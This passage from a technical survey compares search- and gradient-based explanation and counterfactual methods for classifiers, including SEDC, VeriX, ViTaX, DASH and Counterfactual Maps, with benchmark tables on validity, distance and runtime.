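| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 39.6% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
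| Removal of one word | 0.469 | 40.6% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 54.5% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Random ranking | 0.006 | 72.3% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Search did best on the test of changed decisions, which is closely related to comprehensiveness. Its advantage over LIME mostly disappeared in the test where the important words were known. Across the six versions of that test, search was more precise than LIME in one, less precise in two and equally precise in three. The version where search was more precise added a sentence to only one class. Deleting that sentence turns the review into a normal member of the other class, so this version closely matches what the search maximises.

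Zhou and Shah also checked whether the search had found words that mattered only in a few odd combinations, by adding random noise to each word's position in the rankings. The search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods but stayed the highest, even when many words had changed places. The search is therefore unlikely to have exploited the classifier heavily. Together with the tests on known words, this result suggests that search gives a better score and an explanation about as good as LIME's.

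De Cao and colleagues object to using search to find explanations at all. Suppose a classifier determines whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest set of inputs that preserves the answer "more 8s" returns a single 8, although the classifier counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the problem is the objective, not the search. If people want to know which inputs a classifier used, they should define "used" precisely and search for that. The reply is right, but it leaves the hardest part undone, which is writing the definition that the search needs.

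Search can also help interpret the scores of other methods. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) argues that the usual averages of sufficiency and comprehensiveness can mislead. It uses beam search to estimate the highest and lowest scores any ranking could reach, and rescales each method's score by these limits. The estimated limits changed little with beams wider than five.

Zhou and Shah would rather researchers show that an explanation helps someone do something, such as find a fault in a classifier before a company uses it. Their search also has a practical limit here. It only ranks the words, so a user can't tell whether the first word matters slightly more than the second or ten times as much.

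### Removing words until the decision changes

A good set can also be defined as one whose removal changes the predicted class. SEDC, which Martens and Provost developed to explain document classifications, looks for a small set of words that meets this definition. It first removes each word alone. If the class stays the same, it takes the set whose removal lowered the score most, tries adding each remaining word to it separately, and repeats. This is best-first search, because it always extends the most promising set so far.

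Suppose the decision in the example changes when the probability falls below 0.5. Like LVP-BI, the search first removes *c* and then *a*, which isn't enough to change the decision. Removing *b* as well lowers the probability to 0.119 and changes it. A search that stops there returns all three inputs, although removing only *a* and *b* would change the decision.

A ranking can avoid this. Ramon, Martens, Provost and Evgeniou adapted LIME and SHAP into LIME-C and SHAP-C, alternatives to SEDC that remove inputs in order of their attributions until the class changes. Both would remove *a* and then *b* in the example, because their rankings average over many combinations of inputs.

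Ramon and colleagues compared the three methods on 13 data sets of text and of behaviour, such as the web pages a person has visited. SEDC was usually the fastest, but it took much longer on some cases and failed to find a set for some nonlinear classifiers. LIME-C and SHAP-C took little time, and that time varied little between cases. SHAP-C had trouble when one class was much rarer than the other. Ramon and colleagues considered LIME-C a good alternative to SEDC overall. This result reverses the main comparison by Hase and colleagues, probably because SEDC builds its sets one word at a time, while parallel local search can replace an earlier choice.

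### Using sensitivity to order a formal search

None of these methods can prove that the inputs outside the chosen set don't matter, because each tests only a limited number of altered cases. Formal verification can. It uses a program called a solver to analyse the network itself and determine whether any of the infinitely many changes to those inputs within given limits alters the decision.

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, use a solver to find a set of pixels that guarantees the classification of an image. As long as these pixels keep their values, every other pixel can change by up to *ε* without changing the predicted class. Their method, VeriX, works as follows:

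1. Measure each pixel's sensitivity by deleting or inverting it and recording the change in the classifier's confidence.
2. Take the pixels in order, starting with the least sensitive.
3. Ask the solver whether the class could change if this pixel and all the pixels already marked irrelevant varied by up to *ε* at the same time.
4. If it couldn't, mark the pixel as irrelevant. If it could, add the pixel to the explanation and store the altered image that the solver found.

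The solver varies all the irrelevant pixels together, so redundancy doesn't lead to a wrong explanation. In the example, suppose every input may take any value from 0 to 1. The search starts with *b*, the least sensitive input. Varying *b* alone can't bring the probability below 0.5, so *b* is irrelevant. Varying *a* and *b* together can bring it below 0.5, so *a* joins the explanation. Varying *b* and *c* together can't, so *c* is also irrelevant and the explanation is *a* alone. If the search had started with *a*, it would have kept *b* instead.

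The result is minimal in the sense that no single pixel can leave the explanation without breaking the guarantee, but a different order might give a smaller set. Sensitivity provides a good order:

| Method | Handwritten digits: pixels | Seconds | Traffic signs: pixels | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, sensitivity order | 180.6 | 174.77 | 357.0 | 853.91 |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157.47 | 383.5 | 814.18 |
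| Anchors | 494.9 | 13.46 | 557.7 | 26.15 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9.03 | 452.9 | 7.85 |

On handwritten digits, ordering the inputs by sensitivity made VeriX's explanations 39% smaller and took 11% more time. On traffic signs, it made them only 7% smaller. Hase and colleagues' searches relied on gradients to predict the effect of each swap, and the gradients were misleading. VeriX uses sensitivity only to choose the order in which the solver checks the inputs, so a poor order makes the explanation larger but can't make the guarantee false.

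Most of VeriX's running time goes to proving its guarantee. Anchors takes only seconds, but its explanations often failed when the background changed. Wu and colleagues kept the pixels in each explanation and tried 1,000 different backgrounds per image, and the class never changed for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. VeriX's guarantee covers every change up to *ε*, but *ε* was only 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs, which is a much smaller change than a new background. A faster solver that can't always reach an answer cut the time for digits to 106 seconds but increased the average explanation to 330.8 pixels, because VeriX has to keep every pixel that the solver can't prove irrelevant.

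Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, use sensitivity to reduce the number of solver calls. Their method, ViTaX, considers one particular mistake, such as classifying a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign. It ranks the pixels from most to least sensitive by the size of the gradient of the wrong class's score. It then looks for the largest set of pixels, taken in order from the top of this list, that can all vary by up to *ε* without the wrong class scoring higher than the right one.

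Letting more pixels vary can only widen the range of possible outputs. If the guarantee fails for one length, it also fails for every greater length, so ViTaX can find the limit by binary search. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, this takes about ten solver calls, while VeriX needs one per pixel.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, ViTaX took 11.89 seconds per digit and VeriX took 699.91. For traffic signs, the times were 47.23 and 1,536.34 seconds. ViTaX also returned far fewer pixels than VeriX, 121.47 compared with 472.30 for digits and 30.57 compared with 764.97 for traffic signs. VeriX's averages are much larger here than in its own paper, perhaps because the networks and the values of *ε* were different.

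The two sizes measure different things, however. VeriX returns pixels that have to stay fixed, so a small set means little of the image is needed to guarantee the decision. ViTaX returns pixels that may change, so a small set means the guarantee fails after only a few sensitive pixels vary. With a fragile classifier, the set can even be empty. Wang and colleagues count smaller sets as better, which makes sense when comparing rankings on the same classifier, because a good ranking starts with the pixels that can change the decision most easily. By that standard, the gradient did better than integrated gradients, and a random order did worst.

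Each method did better on the test closer to its own purpose. Changing the pixels ViTaX chose moved the classifier much further towards the wrong class, with scores of 0.56 for digits and 0.78 for traffic signs, compared with 0.16 and 0.10 for VeriX. Wang and colleagues also held the chosen pixels fixed and replaced the others with pixels from images of the wrong class. Fixing VeriX's pixels prevented the mistake in 99% of trials for digits and 93% for traffic signs, compared with 97% and 70% for ViTaX.

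## Finding the smallest change that flips a decision

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, write this counterfactual problem as

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*⁰) subject to *f*(*x*) ∈ *Y* and *x* ∈ *A*(*x*⁰)

Here *x*⁰ is the original case, *d* is a distance, *Y* contains the outputs that give the desired decision, and *A*(*x*⁰) contains the changed cases the person could reach. For example, *A*(*x*⁰) can exclude cases with a lower age.

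Inverse classification lowers the probability of the unwanted class as far as a fixed budget for changes allows, whereas the counterfactual problem is to find the smallest change that flips the decision. If the threshold is 0.5, a plan that lowers the probability of default from 0.92 to 0.51 is useful for inverse classification but does not solve the counterfactual problem. Lowering the probability further than 0.5 gains nothing in the counterfactual problem, so the best counterfactual usually lies right at the threshold. A method for one problem can still solve the other. For example, running inverse classification with different budgets can find the smallest budget that reaches the threshold, which is the counterfactual distance.

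The answer also depends on how one measures distance. The *ℓ*₁ distance adds up the sizes of all the changes, *ℓ*₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance, and *ℓ*∞ is the size of the largest single change. In the example with two redundant tests, *a*, *b* and *c* start at 1, 0.9 and 1. The closest cases with a probability of 0.5 are:

| Distance | *a* | *b* | *c* | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
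| *ℓ*₁ | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 | 1.15 |
| *ℓ*₂ | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.861 | 0.804 |
| *ℓ*∞ | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.556 |

The *ℓ*₁ distance favours changing few inputs, while the *ℓ*∞ distance depends only on the largest change, so changing other inputs by the same amount or less does not increase it.

### The main methods

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the best-known gradient method. It penalises missing the target instead of requiring the case to reach it, and uses gradient descent to minimise *λ*(*f*(*x*) − *y*)² + *d*(*x*, *x*⁰), where *y* is the target output. If *λ* is small, the result can fall short of the target. For example, if the output equals a single input that starts at 0, the target is 1 and *d* is the absolute difference, the minimum is at 1 − 1/(2*λ*), which is 0.5 for *λ* = 1 and 0.9 for *λ* = 5. The method therefore has to keep raising *λ* or set *y* beyond the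 decision threshold. DiCE, from 2020, searches for several counterfactuals at once and adds a term that favours sets whose members differ from one another.

Other methods sample new cases or copy values from known ones. Growing Spheres draws random points in shells around the original case, moving outwards until one gets the desired decision, and then undoes any changes that aren't needed for that decision. NICE finds the nearest training case with the desired class and copies its values into the original case one at a time. Copying all of them would produce the neighbour itself, so NICE rarely fails. But it can only combine values from the two cases, and the closest counterfactual usually lies somewhere between them. SEDC does a similar search for text, removing words until the class changes.

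CARE uses a genetic algorithm to pursue several goals together, including reaching the desired class, staying close to the original case, changing few inputs and suggesting actions that suit the user (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025, *GradCFA*). It also tries to keep the changed inputs consistent with the unchanged ones.

Exact solvers translate the classifier and the constraints into a mathematical program. For a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the program has a yes-or-no variable for each unit's state, which is off when the unit returns 0 and on otherwise. Once all the states are fixed, the network is linear and the closest counterfactual is easy to find. The solver must then rule out closer counterfactuals under every other combination of states. MACE, another exact method, uses a logic solver to check repeatedly whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance, and so narrows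 down that distance.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Finding the exact smallest change is NP-hard for ReLU networks, because such a network can represent a satisfiability problem. In satisfiability, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause in a list true. A typical clause is "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃".

To turn the puzzle into a network, give each variable an input between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning true. For each clause, add a unit such as

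max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ − (1 − *x*₃))

With inputs of 0 or 1, this unit returns 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Adding the term *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) for each variable rules out values in between. This term equals the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x*, so it is 0 only when *x* is 0 or 1. The sum of the clause units and these terms is 0 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle.

Now suppose the decision changes only when the sum reaches 0, and every input in the original case is 0.5. A counterfactual then exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so even determining whether a counterfactual exists is as hard as satisfiability. This holds even for a network with a single hidden layer.

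The difficulty arises in practice even on networks with only 64 units per layer. Pal and colleagues gave an exact solver 60 seconds and four processor threads per case. With the *ℓ*₁ distance, it proved an optimum for 94.5% of cases on networks of depth 2, 46.8% at depth 4 and 31.5% at depth 8.

### How DASH combines gradients and search

DASH, the method of Pal and colleagues, uses sensitivity to propose changes and search to choose among them. It works on ReLU networks and keeps up to 16 promising cases, called the beam, that have not yet reached the target. Each of at most ten rounds goes as follows:

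1. Change one input at a time in each case in the beam. Try several distances in both directions, the ends of the permitted range and every permitted category.
2. Run the network on the results, and select up to 16 cases that still miss the target but look promising.
3. Compute the gradient at each selected case and use it to take further steps, which may change several inputs together.
4. Store the closest case that reaches the target, and keep up to 16 of the others as the next beam.

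The distances in the first step come from a bound on sensitivity. For each input *j*, DASH multiplies the absolute values of the weights along every path from that input to the output and adds up the paths. The total, *Lⱼ*, is the most the score can change per unit of the input, because a ReLU never amplifies a change. If the score still has to fall by Δ, changing input *j* alone can't reach the target with a step shorter than

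Δ / *Lⱼ*

DASH tries steps of this length and of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times it. The longer steps are needed because the bound assumes that every unit is on and all paths push in the same direction, so the shortest step is usually too short.

The gradient steps treat the network as linear around the current case. For *ℓ*₁, DASH moves the input with the largest rate by Δ divided by that rate. For *ℓ*₂, it changes all inputs in proportion to their rates, and for *ℓ*∞, it changes them all by the same amount. If no unit switches on or off along the way, the step reaches the target exactly, and under the linear model no shorter step would. Because units often switch, DASH also tries steps from an eighth to 32 times as long, and versions that change only the inputs with the largest rates.

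A third kind of step starts again from the original case, *x*⁰, but uses the gradient found at one of the changed cases. The search may have to move away from *x*⁰ to find a direction that works, and restarting can keep those earlier changes out of the counterfactual.

DASH ranks a case that misses the target by adding the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance remaining, which assumes that the score will keep falling at its average rate so far. It also favors cases that differ from one another. When the search ends, DASH moves the best counterfactual back towards the original case by repeated halving, as long as the decision stays changed.

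The two redundant tests show why the combination helps. Suppose a ReLU network computes max(*a*, *b*) as *b* + max(0, *a* − *b*). The bounds are 4 for *a*, 8 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*. The score has to fall by 2.5, so changing *c* alone would take a step of at least 5, which is more than its range of 1. The shortest step DASH tries for *a* is 2.5/4 = 0.625. This lowers *a* to 0.375, but the score falls only to 2.1 because it now depends on *b*.

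The greedy LVP-BI would remove *c* first and commit to it. DASH keeps the case with the lower *a* as well, and computes the gradient there. The rate for *b* is now 4, so the next step lowers *b* by 2.1/4 = 0.525, to 0.375. The result is the best *ℓ*₁ counterfactual, and DASH reaches it in the first round. The ranking relied on a rough estimate of the total distance, which was 3.9 through the lower *a* when the true figure is 1.15, but this case still ranked ahead of removing *c*, at 5.

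### Tests against nine earlier heuristics

Pal and colleagues tested their method on four data sets: home equity loans (HELOC), loan delinquency (GMC), income (Adult) and reoffending (COMPAS). On each data set, they trained networks of five depths, from 2 to 32 layers, three times each. With 50 cases per network and three distances, this gave 9,000 problems. They also wrote their own versions of all nine earlier methods.

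The table compares DASH with five of these. A valid answer changes the decision and respects every constraint. "Best" means the shortest distance to a valid answer that any of the ten methods found for the same problem.

| Method | Valid | Within 5% of best | Median distance ÷ best | 90th percentile | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 99.4% | 94.6% | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.061 |
| PGD-bisect | 93.6% | 41.1% | 1.55 | 43.45 | 0.298 |
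| Wachter | 93.0% | 37.5% | 1.19 | 18.58 | 1.583 |
| NICE | 98.9% | 14.6% | 1.49 | 6.33 | 0.023 |
| DiCE | 94.5% | 8.0% | 1.44 | 8.86 | 0.001 |
| Growing Spheres | 74.1% | 8.0% | 1.63 | failed | 0.014 |

PGD-bisect, the strongest earlier method by the 5% standard, runs projected gradient descent within a fixed distance and then adjusts the distance. Like Wachter's method, it either comes very close to the best answer or misses it by a wide margin. NICE seldom comes very close, but its bad answers miss by less. A user who needs a tolerable answer every time might reasonably prefer NICE to either gradient method.

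The best distance that any heuristic found may still be far from the true minimum, so Pal and colleagues also compared DASH with proven optima. Exact solvers found and proved the optimum for 3,448 problems on the networks of depth 2, 4 and 8. DASH came within 1% of the optimum on 82.7% of these problems. They are probably the easier ones, since the solvers had to finish within a minute.

Much of DASH's lead comes from its handling of categories, such as type of employment. DASH switches whole categories during the search, while PGD-bisect treats them as continuous numbers and makes them valid again only at the end. With the *ℓ*₂ distance on Adult, which has many categories, DASH found a closer counterfactual than PGD-bisect in 716 of the 717 cases where both answers were valid. On HELOC, which has none, PGD-bisect was closer in 332 of 750 cases and DASH in only 28, although the typical difference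 was about half a percent.

The results also depend on the constraints each method is given. FAB, a method for attacking image classifiers, gave valid answers to only 33.1% of the problems, but when both its answer and DASH's were valid, FAB's was closer more often. FAB scored badly because it often changed inputs that it should have left alone, and Pal and colleagues had not given it those constraints. Its score is therefore a poor measure of how well its gradient steps find the boundary.

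Gradient methods beat DASH when there are many continuous inputs and few constraints. On images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, FAB came within 5% of the best distance in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the distance measure, and DASH did so in 45% to 61%. DASH took about a minute per image with *ℓ*₁, and FAB took less than a fifth of a second. Results were mixed on a network that classifies blood cells from the activity of 50 genes. DASH came within 5% of the best *ℓ*₁ distance for 70.7% of cells, compared with 28.7% for Growing Spheres, the next best method. PGD-bisect came within 5% of the best distance for every cell with both *ℓ*₂ and *ℓ*∞, while DASH did so for 69.3% of cells with *ℓ*₂ and 76.0% with *ℓ*∞.

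### What the gradient and the search contribute

Pal and colleagues tested DASH after removing only the steps that restart from the original case. The share of answers within 5% of the best fell from 95.6% to 90.1% on 900 problems. Every answer was still valid, so the steps shortened counterfactuals but weren't needed to find them.

| Problems | Full DASH | Without steps from the original case |
|---|---|---|
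| *ℓ*₁ | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| *ℓ*₂ | 96.3% | 88.7% |
| *ℓ*∞ | 93.0% | 84.0% |
| COMPAS | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| HELOC | 92.4% | 78.2% |

The steps help when the best answer changes several continuous inputs together, as it often does on HELOC and with *ℓ*₂ or *ℓ*∞. With *ℓ*₁, the best answer often changes a single input, which the one-at-a-time steps already find.

The other ablation extended DASH to also copy single values from the nearest training case with the desired class, as NICE does. The share within 5% stayed at 94.6% and the search took 11% longer, so the neighbour's values added nothing to what the sensitivity steps had already found.

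Neither ablation removes the beam or all the gradient steps, so it is still unclear how much search and gradients each contribute. The comparison with PGD-bisect suggests that trying whole categories matters most on data like Adult, and that gradients account for most of the performance on data like HELOC. Running DASH with a beam of one would show how much it gains from keeping several candidates.

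### Exact answers for random forests

The thresholds in a random forest's trees divide the input space into boxes, and every case in a box gets the same prediction. The closest counterfactual is the nearest point of the nearest box with the desired class. To reach it, one moves each input that lies outside the box's range to the nearer end of that range and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

The number of boxes makes the search difficult. *Counterfactual Maps* extracts them once for each forest and arranges them in a hierarchy, with each group inside a larger box. For a new case, the algorithm skips any group whose outer box is further away than the best answer so far. This never misses the best answer, because nothing inside a box can be closer than the box itself.

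The paper compares its own exact method with OCEAN and four heuristics on forests of 100 trees, using 1,000 cases from each of five data sets. OCEAN is also exact but solves a new optimisation problem for every case. The heuristics are LIRE, EECE, a version of DiCE that samples instead of using gradients, and Feature Tweaking, which looks for changes that flip individual trees. The ratios compare each heuristic's average distance with the optimum.

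| Data set | OCEAN, seconds | Counterfactual Maps, seconds (preparation + search) | LIRE, ratio | EECE, ratio | DiCE, ratio (failures) | Feature Tweaking, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1,143 | 557 + 45 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 (2.2%) | 93.2% |
| Reoffending | 619 | 0.2 + 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 (15.1%) | 41.4% |
| Credit risk | 1,273 | 0.9 + 18 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 (16.6%) | 63.0% |
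| Diabetes | 42,983 | 467 + 32 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.4 (1.0%) | 79.3% |
| Seeds | 5,069 | 120 + 8.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 4.8 (1.0%) | 78.5% |

Some heuristics find changes close to the smallest possible on one data set but several times that distance on another, and the user can't tell which has happened without an exact method. Feature Tweaking often fails because flipping one tree's decision doesn't always change the vote of the whole forest. DiCE took between 866 and 1,951 seconds per 1,000 cases and was slower than Counterfactual Maps on every data set, even when the preparation time for Counterfactual Maps was included. LIRE was usually the fastest, at 0.5 to 24 seconds plus up to 33 seconds for preparation.

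The preparation is worthwhile only when there are enough cases. Counterfactual Maps overtakes OCEAN after about 11 cases on the diabetes data and about 500 on the breast cancer data. Preparation takes longer as forests grow, reaching 6,633 seconds for 1,000 deeper trees on the breast cancer data. A version that stops after a million boxes cut this to 180 seconds. It could still prove that every answer was optimal, because the nearest unexplored region was never closer than the answer it had found.

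### Closeness and other qualities

The closest counterfactual is not always the most useful. A case that barely crosses the threshold may return to the original decision if the classifier changes slightly, and it may not resemble any real person. Sanderson and colleagues therefore compared gradient and genetic methods on several qualities, using a neural network trained on 690 credit applications.

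| Quality | Wachter | DiCE | CARE | GradCFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Share of inputs changed (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Distance from real cases (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Diversity (higher is better) | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Probability of the desired class (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

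CARE, the genetic method, produced the counterfactuals farthest from the original case and changed more than half of the inputs. Its counterfactuals were closer to real cases than those of Wachter's method and DiCE, and they had a higher probability of the desired class. That probability is low for Wachter's method because its counterfactuals are close to the original case, and the nearest counterfactual has a probability close to 0.5.

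Sanderson and colleagues' own method, GradCFA, had the best average across the five scores, 0.81, ahead of DiCE at 0.71, Wachter's method at 0.64 and CARE at 0.63. They chose its settings on the same test cases used in the comparison, which favours it. The ranking also depends on which qualities are included. If diversity were left out, Wachter's method, which does not aim for it, would overtake DiCE.

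GradCFA uses both gradients and search. It follows the gradient of a combined penalty, and when the result isn't good enough, it adds random noise to the inputs it has changed and starts again. Without the noise, the average score fell from 0.81 to 0.73 on the credit data, and by similar amounts on two data sets with more than two classes. Evidently, gradient descent alone was stopping at poor solutions that the noise could help it escape.

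*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, testing 14 methods on 18 data sets with the same data splits and classifiers. No method was best on every measure. Among the methods for single cases, CADEX, which uses gradients, found the closest counterfactuals, and SACE, which builds them from known cases, found some of the most distant. DiCE changed the fewest inputs. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which use models of what realistic data look like, almost always reached the desired class and stayed close to the data. Two of the people behind CEL also developed PPCEF.

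The benchmark has no genetic algorithm, so it can't confirm CARE's weak result. It does directly compare one gradient method with a search, on models that predict a number instead of a class. Wachter's method, which uses gradients, and CEARM, which searches using Bayesian optimisation to choose which cases to try, came about equally close to the target value. Wachter's method took 7.4 seconds and CEARM took 69.5. Furman and colleagues also found the gradient method's answers more realistic.
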